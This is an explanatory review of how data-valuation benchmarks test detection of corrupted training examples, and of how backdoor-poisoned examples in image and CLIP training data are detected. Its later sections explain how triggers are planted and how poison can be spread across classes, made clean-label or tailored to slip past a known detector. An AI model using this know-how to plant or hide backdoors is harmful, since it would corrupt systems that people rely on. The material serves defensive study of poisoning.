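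A defender who knew the trigger could include it in the utility, for example by subtracting the attack success rate from the clean accuracy. Leave-one-out might still miss the poison. If 250 poisoned documents are enough for a backdoor, removing one of 500 would make almost no difference. Data Shapley would divide their effect among all 500, leaving each with a small share. But anyone who knew the trigger could usually search the training set for it instead.

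Data-OOB does not use clean validation accuracy, but a successful backdoor could distort its scores even more. Each of its models trains on about 63% of the poisoned examples. If that is enough to learn the trigger, the models trained without D will still predict "cat" for D because of its patch. Their predictions match D's label, so D gets a high score.

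## How do benchmarks test whether valuation methods find corrupted examples?

Nobody knows the true value of a training example, so researchers test valuation methods by planting errors. In the standard test, they corrupt a known share of the training examples in a dataset presumed to be clean. The valuation method then scores every example, and the researchers check whether the corrupted ones rank lowest.

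### Ways to measure success

Suppose a method ranks ten examples from the lowest score to the highest, and the two with wrong labels come first and third.

An inspection curve shows what share of the wrong labels a person would find by checking examples in that order. Here, checking one example finds one of the two wrong labels, and checking three finds both. Yoon and colleagues used such curves to test DVRL on six datasets after giving random labels to 20% of the training examples. They drew one reference line for a perfect ranking, which finds every wrong label within the first 20% of examples, and another for a random ranking, which finds them in proportion to the number checked.

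To calculate precision, recall and F1, someone has to decide where to stop flagging, and the result depends on that choice:

| Examples flagged | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest one | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Lowest three | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Lowest five | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.57 |
| All ten | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.33 |

The area under the precision-recall curve, also called average precision, does not require a cut-off. It is the average of the precision at each point where the ranking reaches another wrong label, which here is (1.00 + 0.67) / 2, or 0.83. A random ranking of a large dataset scores about the same as the noise rate. *AQuA* (Goswami, Sanil and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark for label-error detectors, includes average precision as one of several measures.

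Other tests use the scores to filter the training data and measure how well the resulting model performs. Yoon and colleagues removed the lowest-valued examples from their noisy datasets a few at a time and retrained the model. Accuracy tended to rise slowly and then fall, as one would expect if the wrong labels went first. They also found that the highest-valued 60–70% of a dataset with no added noise could train a model about as well as the whole set. So if a model does no worse after cleaning, the method may have removed only redundant examples.

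### OpenDataVal

Jiang and colleagues compared 11 valuation methods on nine datasets: six tables of numbers, two collections of text and one of images. They used pretrained models to turn the texts and images into embeddings. Each run had 1,000 training examples and 100 validation examples. The researchers corrupted 5%, 10%, 15% or 20% of the training examples by either changing the label or adding random numbers to the input. Methods that need a prediction model used logistic regression, a simple classifier that adds up weighted inputs. They repeated every experiment 50 times.

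To choose a cut-off, they split the scores into two groups using k-means clustering, which makes the scores within each group as close together as possible. They flagged the group with the lower average and calculated F1.

On MiniBooNE, a set of particle-physics measurements, with 20% of labels wrong, Data-OOB had an F1 of 0.65. KNN-Shapley came second with 0.53, and random scores got 0.29. Clustering splits random scores into two groups of about equal size, so the flagged group contains about half the wrong labels (a recall of 0.5), and 20% of its labels are wrong (a precision of 0.2). This gives an F1 of 2 × 0.2 × 0.5 / (0.2 + 0.5), or 0.29. Flagging all 1,000 examples would do slightly better, at 0.33, so a method that narrowly beats random scores may be unable to tell wrong labels from correct ones.

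Data-OOB's 0.65 is much better than that, but it is hard to interpret in practice because different results can produce the same score. The method could have flagged 200 examples, 130 of them correctly, which would leave a reviewer with 70 false alarms. It could also have flagged 350, 179 of them correctly, which would leave 171.

The researchers summarised their findings by comparing each method with random scores:

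| Method | Finding wrong labels | Finding noisy inputs | Removing the most valuable examples first | Adding the least valuable examples first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data-OOB | Much better | Better | No better | Much better |
| Data Shapley, Beta Shapley, KNN-Shapley | Better | Better | Much better | Much better |
| DVRL | Better | No better | Better | Much better |
| LAVA | No better | Much better | Better | Better |
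| AME | No better | No better | Much better | Better |
| Leave-one-out, Data Banzhaf, "InfluenceFunction" | No better | No better | Better | Better |
| Volume-based Shapley | No better | No better | No better | No better |

In the last two tests, a good method should make the model less accurate, because the model loses its best examples or trains on the worst ones. Neither test measures how removing the lowest-valued examples to clean the data affects accuracy.

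Data-OOB was the best at finding wrong labels, but removing its highest-scoring examples often hurt the model less than removing random ones. This makes sense because the highest scores go to examples whose labels are easy to predict, and the training set probably contains many others like them.

Data Banzhaf's poor result may be due more to the computing budget than to the method. It used 1,000 models, so each example's score was the difference between two averages over about 500 models each. If the models' accuracies had a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, that difference would have a random error of about 3 × √(1/500 + 1/500), or 0.19 points. Adding one example to a training set of about 500 would usually change accuracy by less than that.

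### The same test with a different model

Wibiral and colleagues repeated the test on OpenDataVal's six tabular datasets to evaluate their method, LossVal. They used a neural network with five hidden layers instead of logistic regression. The table gives average F1 over the four noise rates. The last two rows follow from the noise rates alone and are not from their paper.

| Method | Wrong labels | Noisy inputs |
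|---|---|---|
| LossVal, 30 passes through the data | 0.544 | 0.204 |
| LossVal, 5 passes | 0.445 | 0.213 |
| KNN-Shapley | 0.355 | 0.250 |
| Data-OOB | 0.244 | 0.186 |
| DVRL | 0.226 | 0.187 |
| Data Shapley | 0.212 | 0.191 |
| Data Banzhaf | 0.184 | 0.162 |
| LAVA | 0.099 | 0.329 |
| AME | 0.074 | 0.069 |
| Flagging everything | 0.218 | 0.218 |
| Flagging a random half | 0.194 | 0.194 |

Data-OOB was clearly the best method for finding wrong labels in OpenDataVal, but in Wibiral and colleagues' first test it barely beat flagging every example. On four of the six datasets, including MiniBooNE, it scored between 0.190 and 0.209, about what random flagging would get. Wibiral and colleagues noticed the difference from OpenDataVal and reran Data-OOB with logistic regression, which worked much better. They report that LossVal still did as well or better.

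The neural networks may have learned too little. Each was trained for five passes through 1,000 examples in batches of 128, or about 40 updates, except in the longer LossVal run. Data-OOB depends on these networks' predictions, so it would do worse if they were poor. LossVal did well even with five passes, but Wibiral and colleagues had tuned its learning rate separately and used OpenDataVal's default settings for the other methods.

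Jiang and colleagues also tried two other prediction models, decision trees and support vector machines, and the leading methods stayed the same. That check did not include a neural network, which most developers of large systems would use.

DVRL also did better in its creators' tests than in those of other teams. Yoon and colleagues reported that it consistently beat Data Shapley and came close to a perfect ranking on three of the six datasets. In OpenDataVal, the two methods were in the same middle group for finding wrong labels, and in the LossVal paper they scored almost the same. The results may differ because Yoon and colleagues used 400 validation examples for tables and 800 for images, while the other two teams used 100.

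### How the cut-off can decide the winner

Wibiral and colleagues also tested regression, in which a model predicts a number instead of a class. Seven of the methods, including Data-OOB and Data Shapley, had an F1 of 0.002 for wrong labels. A method that flagged one random example out of 1,000, of which 200 had wrong labels, would get the same score on average. It would flag a wrong label 20% of the time, so its average F1 would be about 2 × 0.2 / (1 + 200), or 0.002.

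Five of the seven methods also had identical average inspection curves, to two decimal places, for every type of noise. The most likely explanation is that they gave every example the same score. That would suggest a fault in the set-up, and we could learn little from the results about how well the methods can find errors.

The choice of measure also changed the order of two other methods. By F1, DVRL did better than KNN-Shapley at finding wrong labels in regression, with 0.247 against 0.154. By the average of the inspection curve, KNN-Shapley did better, with 58.9% against 49.7%. A random ranking averages about 50%, so DVRL's ranking contained no useful information. (The published table of curve averages seems to have its columns for label noise and mixed noise swapped, but KNN-Shapley is ahead in both.)

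Clustering can also make a useless ranking look worse than random. AME scores many examples at exactly zero, which can leave only a few in the low group. Its F1 for wrong labels is 0.074, far below the 0.194 from random flagging, yet its average inspection curve is almost exactly 50%.

On real data, this cut-off would also flag some examples even if none were corrupted, because k-means always produces two groups when the scores differ.

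Pickler and colleagues avoided these problems by making every detector flag as many examples as there were wrong labels. This compares rankings fairly, but a developer rarely knows how many labels are wrong and would still have to decide how many examples to flag.

### Does the test measure value or label disagreement?

The standard test scores a valuation method only on finding wrong labels, although a mislabelled example can do little harm and a correctly labelled one can be useless. The test may therefore favour methods that compare labels with predictions over those that measure value.

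Data-OOB's results fit this explanation, and so does an experiment that removed parts of LossVal. Without its transport distance, LossVal is just a weighted training loss, which works much like small-loss selection because it reduces the weight of examples whose labels the model fits badly. This loss alone found wrong labels about as well as the full method, with an F1 of 0.546 compared with 0.544. The transport distance did help with noisy inputs, raising F1 from 0.153 to 0.204.

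Wibiral and colleagues also tried using the scores to choose new data. They used each method to predict which unseen car-crash tests would be most useful, then added those tests to the training set of a model that predicts crash severity. LossVal, which had been the best method at finding planted errors, did no better than random selection on this task. The model's mean squared error was 0.234 before any tests were added, 0.237 after adding random tests, and 0.244 after adding the tests LossVal chose. These differences are within the margin of error, and the researchers note that no method did much better than another. Their discussion nevertheless says that LossVal performed best on this task, which their results contradict.

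*Efficient Banzhaf-Based Data Valuation for k-Nearest Neighbors Classification* flipped 5% of the labels and compared two kinds of utility for a nearest-neighbour classifier. A "soft" utility counts the share of neighbours with the right label, and a "hard" one counts only whether the final prediction is right. Methods with a soft utility found more of the flipped labels, but many of those labels had little effect on the model. The paper's method with a hard utility found fewer, yet removing the examples it flagged raised accuracy significantly. Ranking the methods by F1 alone would have put the more useful one lower.

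Some newer methods check labels explicitly. In *KAIROS*, Zhu, Prashant and colleagues (2025) proposed a score with one part for inputs and another for labels. The label part uses a classifier trained on a clean reference set and measures how far its predictions for an example are from the given label. They report that KAIROS finds corrupted examples earlier than rival methods. Even if that result holds up, it would be as much evidence that KAIROS detects wrong labels well as that it measures value well.

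KNN-Shapley rewards label agreement, which can lead it to assign high values to errors in complementary labels. These labels name a class that an example does not belong to. A photograph of a cat might have the label "not a dog". If an error changes this to "not a cat", the word "cat" matches the labels of similar validation images, and the match raises the photograph's KNN-Shapley value. In *CAVA* (2026), KNN-Shapley ranked the wrong complementary labels as the most valuable data on every dataset.

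Researchers would have to test valuation methods and simpler label checks on the same data to find out whether valuation adds anything. OpenDataVal's 11 methods do not include the label checks confident learning or AUM, and neither AQuA nor the benchmark by Pickler and colleagues includes the valuation methods Data Shapley, KNN-Shapley or Data Banzhaf.

### Planted errors and real ones

Random label changes are easier to find than many real errors, as Pickler and colleagues showed. OpenDataVal is also limited because seven of its nine datasets have only two classes. In those, a wrong label can only be the other class, so the benchmark provides little evidence about how well methods find errors between a few similar classes among many.

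The noisy inputs are also unusual. Jiang and colleagues scaled each column of their tables to a standard deviation of 1, then added random noise with a standard deviation of 2 to the chosen examples. With 50 columns, this raises an example's average squared distance from the centre of the data from 50 to 250. In many datasets, a simple search for extreme values would find such an example without any valuation method. A blurred thumbnail or badly extracted web page may not stand out this way. Wibiral and colleagues added noise with a standard deviation of only 1, so the two sets of results for noisy inputs are not directly comparable.

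The original data may also contain wrong labels that the benchmark treats as correct. The 2021 audit of test sets found that at least 2.9% of the labels in a set of IMDB film reviews were wrong, and OpenDataVal uses IMDB reviews too. If its 1,000 training reviews had the same error rate, they would contain about 29 wrong labels, and adding 50 more would make 79. A perfect detector would flag all 79, but the benchmark would count 29 of them as false alarms and give it an F1 of 2 × 50 / (79 + 50), or 0.78.

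Some tests use unrealistically high noise rates. Goswami and colleagues criticise earlier studies for corrupting more than half of the labels, and sometimes up to 80%. *For-Value* (2025), which presents a valuation method for fine-tuning language models and image-text models, includes a test on cat and dog photographs with half the labels swapped. When half the labels in a two-class dataset are wrong at random, the labels give no information about which animal is in the picture, so any success must come from the 200 reference images used to score the examples or from the model's earlier training.

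OpenDataVal's corruption rates of 5–20% are also far too high for poisoning. Suppose a detector flags 65% of corrupted examples and 8.75% of clean ones. Its F1 would be 0.65 if 20% of examples were corrupted, but only about 0.13 if 1% were. In the second case, only about 7% of the examples it flagged would be corrupted. At a poison rate of 0.01%, a set of 1,000 training examples would usually contain no poison.

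A few studies use errors that nobody planted. Jiang and colleagues mention two, both involving members of their team. One used Beta Shapley to find mislabelled images in CIFAR-100, and the other used Data Shapley to find low-quality chest X-rays. Goswami and colleagues point out that people who check only the flagged examples can measure precision but not recall. *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* uses errors made by automatic labelling rules. The correct labels are known, so researchers can measure both.

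Valuation tests include deliberate poisoning less often than noise. Zhu and colleagues test backdoors as well as label and input noise, but the OpenDataVal and LossVal experiments do not include backdoors. A method's rank in those experiments therefore doesn't indicate whether it would find one.

### Clean validation data and small training sets

The validation labels in these tests are clean, so methods that use them have information that Data-OOB does not. A hundred clean labels would not cost much to collect, and Yoon and colleagues found that even ten were enough for reasonable results on one dataset, Adult. But 100 examples could cover at most a tenth of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Pickler and colleagues tuned their classifiers on validation data as noisy as the training data, because a clean set would require manual labelling.

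Small training sets make the slowest methods practical, but they also make each example more important. Most methods in OpenDataVal train 1,000 models to score 1,000 examples, and training one model per example would be impractical for a web crawl. Faster methods can run on a much larger scale. The *CAVA* experiments used a million training examples made by altering CIFAR-10 images, gave 25% of them wrong complementary labels, and scored them all in about four minutes. However, CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, so the test contained about 20 versions of each picture and had far less variety than a million different photographs.

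### When better detection does not improve the model

AQuA shows why a benchmark should measure both detection and the model trained after cleaning. Goswami and colleagues tested four label-error detectors: AUM, confident learning, CINCER (designed to ask an expert about suspicious examples) and SimiFeat (which compares each example's label with its neighbours' labels). They used images, text, tables and time series, with four kinds of artificial label noise at rates of 0%, 2%, 10% and 40%.

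SimiFeat found the wrong labels best, CINCER was almost as good, and confident learning was the worst. But models trained without the flagged examples were usually not significantly more accurate than models trained on all the noisy data. For CIFAR-10 with uniform noise, the average test score was 63.2 without cleaning, 63.4 with SimiFeat and 65.0 with CINCER. With confident learning it was 36.9, presumably because the method removed too many good examples. Goswami and colleagues conclude that most of the models were already fairly robust to label noise.

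The detection scores are also less impressive than they look, because Goswami and colleagues used a weighted F1. This averages the F1 for wrong labels and the F1 for correct labels, weighted by how common each kind of label is. A detector that flags nothing gets 97.0 at a noise rate of 2%, 85.3 at 10% and 45.0 at 40%, an average of 75.8. Under uniform noise, AUM scored between 75.6 and 76.0 on 11 of the 16 datasets in the results, so it may have flagged almost nothing on those 11. On CIFAR-10, even SimiFeat scored only 76.7.

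This also complicates the finding that errors are harder to detect when they depend on the particular example. On many datasets, AUM's score fell from about 75.7 under uniform noise to about 69.5 under instance-dependent noise. The score could fall this way even if both kinds of error were equally hard to detect, if AUM flagged almost nothing in both cases and the instance-dependent noise changed more labels.

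### What a more informative test would include

The audits of ImageNet's validation set and RVL-CDIP would allow a more realistic test, because people have checked every example. Researchers could treat each set as training data, run each valuation method on it with the original labels, and measure precision and recall on naturally occurring errors. RVL-CDIP would be especially useful because many of its errors follow a pattern. On ImageNet, researchers could also measure how often each method flags correctly labelled examples from rare or difficult classes.

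Benchmarks should compare valuation methods with simple label-error detectors, such as AUM, and with a classifier trained only on the clean validation examples. If the classifier did as well as a valuation method, the clean labels would explain that method's success. Researchers should also tune all methods with the same effort, allow them the same amount of computation, and try several kinds of prediction model.

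Researchers could compare the methods' rankings using average precision, which doesn't require a cut-off. They could then separately test each method's rule for choosing a cut-off, using corruption rates from zero to 20%. F1 scores would be easier to interpret alongside the scores for flagging no examples, all of them and a random half. Tests for poisoning would need much larger training sets with very few poisoned examples, scored separately from accidental errors.

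Yoon and colleagues give a good example of how to measure the benefit of cleaning. They trained a network on CIFAR-100 with 40% of the labels randomly corrupted, and it reached 50.7% accuracy. Their valuation method, DVRL, raised this to 66.6%, while a network trained on only the correctly labelled 60% reached 74.6%. DVRL therefore achieved about two thirds of the gain from removing exactly the mislabelled images. A network trained on only the 1,000 clean validation images reached 9.9%, so those images alone could not account for DVRL's result.

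Researchers could also keep secret which labels are wrong, so that nobody can tune a method to them. OpenDataVal has a public leaderboard for datasets where this information is hidden from participants. *DataPerf* (2022) describes a series of contests on data selection, cleaning and acquisition, each with a fixed task and a baseline to beat. Real errors would suit such contests, but the organisers would need a new audit, because the original and corrected ImageNet labels are already public.

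## How are backdoored examples found?

A backdoor barely changes a model's accuracy on clean inputs, so valuation methods can miss the examples that caused it. But those examples usually leave other traces in the trained model, so most backdoor detectors first train a model on the untrusted data, then look at how it processes each example.

### What a backdoor leaves in a model

Each layer of a classifier turns an image into a list of numbers called a representation. An attacker might add a small patch to some photographs of cars and label them "cat". Because the patch reliably predicts the label "cat", training strengthens the model's response to it. The patch then shifts the representations of all the poisoned images in the same direction, away from those of real cats.

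Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, measured how backdoored examples shift the representations in networks trained on CIFAR-10. When they added images of cars with a small mark to the "cat" class, the spread of the representations in their most variable direction (the top singular value) rose from 1,017 to 1,884, while the spread in the next most variable direction rose only from 892 to 1,031. The same calculation on raw pixels did not reveal the poisoned images, because ordinary differences between photographs are much larger than the difference a small mark makes.

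Models also tend to learn poisoned examples unusually fast. *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tracked the loss during training and found that it usually fell much faster on poisoned images than on clean ones. All the poisoned images push the model towards one class, so they change its parameters in more similar ways than clean images do. Small patches were an exception, which the model learned more slowly than the clean images, possibly because random cropping and flipping during training disrupt them.

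### Spectral signatures, step by step

The method that Tran and colleagues proposed looks for the shared direction:

1. Train a network on the whole dataset, including any poison.
2. Take the representations of all examples with one label, and subtract their average from each.
3. Find the direction v in which these centred representations vary most.
4. Score each example by its squared projection onto that direction, ((rᵢ − r̄) · v)², where rᵢ is its representation and r̄ is the average.
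5. Remove the examples with the highest scores, 1.5 times as many as the largest number of poisoned examples that might be present.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 for every other label, then retrain the network from scratch.

Here is an invented class of eight images, with representations of only two numbers:

| Image | Representation | After centring | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, clean | (4, 2) | (−1, −3) | 8 |
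| 2, clean | (2, 4) | (−3, −1) | 8 |
| 3, clean | (7, 3) | (2, −2) | 0 |
| 4, clean | (3, 7) | (−2, 2) | 0 |
| 5, clean | (6, 2) | (1, −3) | 2 |
| 6, clean | (2, 6) | (−3, 1) | 2 |
| 7, poisoned | (9, 7) | (4, 2) | 18 |
| 8, poisoned | (7, 9) | (2, 4) | 18 |

The average is (5, 5). The centred points vary most along the rising diagonal, v = (0.71, 0.71), where their squared projections add up to 56, compared with 40 along the falling diagonal. Image 7 scores (4 + 2)² / 2 = 18. Neither number alone would separate the poisoned images from the clean ones. For example, clean image 3 and poisoned image 8 both have 7 as their first number. A defender who expected two poisoned images would remove three images, the two poisoned ones and either image 1 or image 2.

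On CIFAR-10, Tran and colleagues added 250 or 500 poisoned images to one class of 5,000 images. The trigger then worked on 74% to almost 100% of test images. In most runs, the method removed all or all but a few of the poisoned images. After retraining, the attack success rate was at most 1.5 percentage points above the rate at which a clean network makes the same mistake.

The worst run left 57 of 250 poisoned images in place, but these were too few to sustain the backdoor, and retraining cut its success rate from 74.2% to 2.0%. This backdoor was also the weakest before cleaning, which makes sense because a model that has not learned a trigger well will not clearly separate triggered images from clean ones.

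The method discards a lot of clean data. With 500 poisoned images, it removes 750 from each of the ten classes, so at least 7,000 of the 7,500 images it removes are clean. Test accuracy still stayed between 92% and 93%. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) also applies the method to models trained on computer code.

### Clusters and robust covariance

Activation Clustering, which NIST describes, uses the same representations but divides each class into groups. In the example above, the best division into two groups puts images 7 and 8 together. A clean class can also divide naturally, for instance into indoor and outdoor cats, so the defender needs a way to tell a suspicious group from an innocent one, such as checking its size.

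Natural variation among clean images can also cause spectral signatures to miss poisoned ones. Suppose the example had two copies of each clean image but still only two poisoned images. The squared projections would add up to 71 along the rising diagonal and 76 along the falling one, so the method would pick the falling diagonal. Eight of the 12 clean images would then score 8, while the other four and both poisoned images would score only 2.

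SPECTRE, a later method, addresses this problem. It first estimates the covariance of the clean examples, which describes how they vary, using a robust method that a few outliers cannot distort much. It then rescales the representations so that clean examples vary equally in every direction, a step called whitening. In the enlarged example, the clean images vary much less along the rising diagonal than along the falling one. If the covariance estimate were perfect, whitening would place the poisoned images 4.9 standard deviations from the clean average, and the rising diagonal would again have the greatest spread.

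### Separating examples by early loss

Anti-Backdoor Learning (ABL) relies on models learning poisoned examples faster than clean ones. It sets aside the examples with the lowest loss early in training and later trains the model to unlearn them. Small-loss selection, which is used to handle ordinary label noise, keeps these low-loss examples, so on poisoned data it might keep the poison and discard clean examples.

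ABL can fail completely when the model doesn't learn the poison fast enough. Wu and colleagues tested it on a clean-label attack on CIFAR-10 and had it set aside 500 suspect images. All 500 were poisoned when the poison rate was 10%, but none were when it was 5%. The 10% case was extreme, because each class makes up a tenth of CIFAR-10, so a clean-label attack at that rate has to alter every image in its target class.

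*Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2026) reports that most low-loss examples are poisoned but that some clean examples have equally low loss, so no fixed threshold separates the two precisely. Its method deliberately strengthens the backdoor by retraining a model on the half of the data with the lowest loss, where poison is more concentrated, and making it unlearn the other half. More of the poisoned examples then have low loss, and the defender uses this model to filter the data before training a clean model.

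### Starting from a few trusted examples

A detector can use a small set of examples known to be clean to learn what normal variation looks like. *SCR* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses 30 trusted images per class. It trains a classifier on the untrusted data and, for each image, finds the weighted average of trusted images with the same label that is closest to the image's representation. It then subtracts this average, leaving the part of the representation that a weighted average of trusted images cannot reproduce.

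An unusual clean image may also leave a large remainder, so SCR looks for a shift that many images in a class share. It estimates the size of the shift in every class and picks out any class whose shift is far larger than usual. Within that class, it flags images whose remainders point strongly in the shared direction, with a cut-off based on the trusted images. When Yang and colleagues skipped the step that picks out suspicious classes, SCR wrongly flagged between 47% and 63% of clean images.

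Confusion Training gives trusted images deliberately wrong labels that keep changing, and trains the model on them along with the suspect data. This makes clean examples hard to fit, but the model can still learn the link between a trigger and its target label. Examples whose given labels the model still predicts are therefore suspicious. ASSET also starts from a clean set and uses training to separate the losses of clean and poisoned examples.

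All of these methods need a clean trusted set. Collecting one by hand is feasible for CIFAR-10, where SCR needs 300 images, but ImageNet's 1,000 classes would require 30,000. Meta-Sift is meant to help by finding a clean subset within a poisoned dataset.

### Captioned images from the web

Web captions do not divide images into classes, so methods that examine one class at a time do not apply directly. In *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, Huang and colleagues instead looked for images in sparse regions of CLIP's representation space. They added poison to the 2.3 million Conceptual Captions 3M pairs that they could still download, then trained CLIP models on the resulting data.

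Poisoned images cluster tightly, far from clean ones, so in the full dataset their nearest neighbours would be other poisoned images. The researchers avoided this by comparing each image with a random batch of 2,048 pairs. At a poison rate of 0.01%, a batch contains 0.2 poisoned images on average, so a poisoned image's nearest neighbours are almost always clean and relatively far away.

The simplest score is the distance to the 16th nearest neighbour. Another, called SLOF, compares this distance with the same measurement for the image's neighbours:

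SLOF(q) = (1/k) × Σ d(q) / d(o), summed over the k nearest neighbours o

Here d is the distance to the k-th nearest neighbour. If d is 0.9 for an image and 0.3 for each of its neighbours, the image's score is 3, which suggests that it is an outlier. A third score, DAO, also adjusts for how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance.

The table compares SLOF with two older detectors, all tested with a ResNet-50 image encoder. Cognitive Distillation finds the smallest part of an image that preserves the model's output. Each score is an AUC, the probability that a detector ranks a poisoned image as more suspicious than a clean one, so random guessing would score 50%. The last column shows the attack success rate before and after the researchers removed the 10% of pairs with the highest DAO scores and retrained the model.

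| Trigger | Poison rate | SLOF | Cognitive Distillation | ABL | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small patch | 0.01% | 99.9% | 97.2% | 27.9% | 100% → 0% |
| Small patch, clean-label | 0.07% | 97.1% | 48.7% | 63.5% | 95.0% → 0% |
| Photo filter | 0.1% | 99.6% | 98.3% | 61.7% | 78.7% → 9.6% |
| Faint overlaid picture | 0.1% | 99.9% | 99.6% | 60.1% | 75.9% → 0.6% |
| Three triggers with different targets | 0.1% | 98.7% | 95.3% | 53.2% | 74.7% → 15.0% |

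An AUC of 99.9% still means many false alarms when poison is this rare. To catch 95% of the images with the small patch, SLOF would wrongly flag 0.25% of clean images, or about 5,700 false alarms for some 220 poisoned images. For the clean-label attack, it would wrongly flag 11% of clean images, or roughly 260,000.

The false alarms did little harm to the models. Removing a tenth of the data lowered accuracy on ImageNet by less than one percentage point in most cases, perhaps because many of the outliers were useless anyway. However, accuracy was only about 17% before filtering, so these results do not show how much accuracy a much better model would lose.

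Detection took about 15 minutes on four A100 GPUs, compared with 4.1 hours for ABL and 11.2 hours for Cognitive Distillation. Most of the computation went into training the CLIP model beforehand, which took about 100 GPU-hours.

Detection also depends on the choice of image encoder. With a vision transformer, SLOF's AUC for the clean-label attack fell to 71.5%, although that backdoor worked only 19% of the time. Huang and colleagues suggest cleaning the data with ResNet-50 even if the final model has a different design.

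They also searched the original dataset, without added poison. Many of the top-ranked images were placeholders with the message "this image is no longer available", still paired with the captions of the missing photographs. Others were similar pictures of birthday cakes, which appeared 798 times with the same caption.

The researchers suspected that models had learned the cakes as an accidental backdoor. They searched for a pattern that would make a model match any image to the cake caption, and found one that worked on 92% of ImageNet test images. For a public model trained on a related dataset, Conceptual 12M, they found a pattern that worked on 99%. As a check, they repeated the search with a caption about great white sharks, and those patterns worked on only 45% and 13% of images.

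That comparison favours the backdoor explanation, but it was not quite fair because the search for the cake pattern started from a picture of a cake, while the shark searches started from random values. Nothing suggests that anyone planted the cakes, so they are a real example of NIST's point that a backdoor can look the same as a natural feature of the data.

### Comparing detectors across attacks

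New detectors usually do well in their inventors' own tests. For BackdoorBench, Wu and colleagues tested 12 attacks against 16 defences on four image datasets, with poison rates from 0.1% to 10%. They measured the attack success rate and clean accuracy after each defence, which shows whether the defence worked but not how many examples it flagged correctly. Most defences easily removed backdoors triggered by simple patches, but an older attack that blends a faint picture into the whole image was much harder to remove. Most defences also did considerably worse on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, than on the other three datasets, which have fewer classes or smaller images.

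In a newer comparison, Yang and colleagues measured how well detectors find poisoned examples, using 12 attacks on CIFAR-10 and nine on each of the other datasets. The poisoned examples usually made up 1% or 5% of the training set. The table gives each detector's average recall.

| Detector | What it examines | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCR | Shared shift away from trusted images | 99.7% | 99.9% | 99.8% |
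| SPECTRE | Spread of representations after whitening | 86.0% | 65.6% | 66.1% |
| SAM-Beatrix | As Beatrix, after training that amplifies the backdoor | 83.2% | 68.8% | 77.8% |
| Beatrix | Unusual combinations of activations | 81.2% | 37.4% | 53.7% |
| Confusion Training | Examples still learned despite wrong labels | 80.3% | 62.0% | 87.0% |
| PSBD | Changes in predictions when parts of the network are switched off | 74.1% | 54.8% | 53.0% |
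| AGPD | Gradients of activations | 71.2% | 43.3% | 63.9% |
| FLARE | Activations from several layers | 41.3% | 52.7% | 33.3% |
| SCAn | Separate populations within a class | 40.0% | 65.9% | 65.7% |

The older detectors' results varied widely between attacks, which the averages don't show. On CIFAR-10, Confusion Training found at least 83% of the poisoned examples in each of ten of the twelve attacks and none in the other two. Yang and colleagues also gave SPECTRE the target class and the number of poisoned examples, which a real defender wouldn't know.

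SCR led by a wide margin in a test that suited it. Every attack had a single target class, as SCR's search for an unusual class assumes. The researchers also left out attacks with success rates of 80% or less, which removed three of the four clean-label attacks from CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. No independent team has yet repeated the comparison.

SCR also wrongly flagged 1.96% of CIFAR-10's clean images on average, or nearly 1,000. That share is small, but if SCR singled out only the target class, as intended, the false alarms would be about a fifth of that class's clean images. It flagged nothing in datasets without any poison.

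### Why some poison is harder to find

Rare poison has less influence on the statistics of a class. Tran and colleagues proved that spectral signatures work if

‖μ_clean − μ_poison‖² ≥ 6σ² / ε

where the left side is the squared distance between the average clean and poisoned representations, ε is the poisoned share of the class, and σ² is the most that either group varies in any direction. If 10% of the class is poisoned, the averages must be 7.7σ apart. At 1% the distance rises to 24σ, and at 0.01% to 245σ. The method can work at smaller distances, but the proof then offers no guarantee.

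*Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025) tested other detectors, which judge whether a whole model has a backdoor. At low poison rates, they also detected far fewer backdoored models than their original papers had reported at higher rates.

The density scores for CLIP rely on the poison being rare. At a poison rate of 10%, SLOF's AUC for the small patch fell to 63%. A batch of 2,048 then contained about 205 poisoned images, so all 16 neighbours used to score a poisoned image could also be poisoned. Comparing each image with its 256th neighbour restored the AUC to almost 100%.

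Higher poison rates can also leave a stronger backdoor after filtering, even if the poison is easier to detect. In BackdoorBench, attack success after spectral signatures or Activation Clustering generally rose with the poison rate. The backdoor in the retrained model depends on how much poison remains. A filter that catches 90% of 2,500 poisoned images leaves 250, which was enough for a backdoor in Tran's experiments, while a filter that catches only half of 100 leaves 50.

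Clean-label poison evades detectors that rely on a conflict between an image's content and its label. In Yang's tests on CIFAR-10, PSBD found on average 97% of dirty-label poison but only 28% of clean-label poison. Beatrix showed the opposite pattern, finding 74% of dirty-label poison and 96% of clean-label poison. A defender who doesn't know the type of attack would therefore have to run more than one detector.

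Spreading poison over several classes weakens methods that examine each class separately. If an attacker divides 250 poisoned images among ten classes, each class has only 25, and the distance that Tran's guarantee requires roughly triples. SCR would also have difficulty if most classes contained a similar shift, because none would stand out. Yang and colleagues leave attacks with several targets to future work.

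### Attacks designed for a known detector

*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) points out that every detector relies on an assumption that an attacker can try to break. Methods based on representations assume that the model represents poisoned and clean examples differently, so an attacker can design poisoned examples that are harder to tell apart from clean ones. Against one such attack, the detector Beatrix found 41% of the poisoned examples on CIFAR-10 and 7% on Tiny ImageNet.

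Huang and colleagues tested an attacker who could interfere with CLIP's training to lower the outlier scores of poisoned images. SLOF detected the poison slightly better with this interference than without it. An attacker who only plants material on the web cannot interfere with training, but could adapt the images or captions instead. The experiment did not test that approach.

### Finding an example and removing the behaviour

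Deleting a poisoned example from a dataset does not change a model that has already learned from it, so the usual remedy is to retrain from scratch on the remaining data. When Yang and colleagues did this after cleaning with SCR, the average attack success rate fell below 1% on all three datasets. It stayed between 60% and 94% when they instead removed the same number of randomly chosen images from the same classes, so shrinking the target class does not explain the drop.

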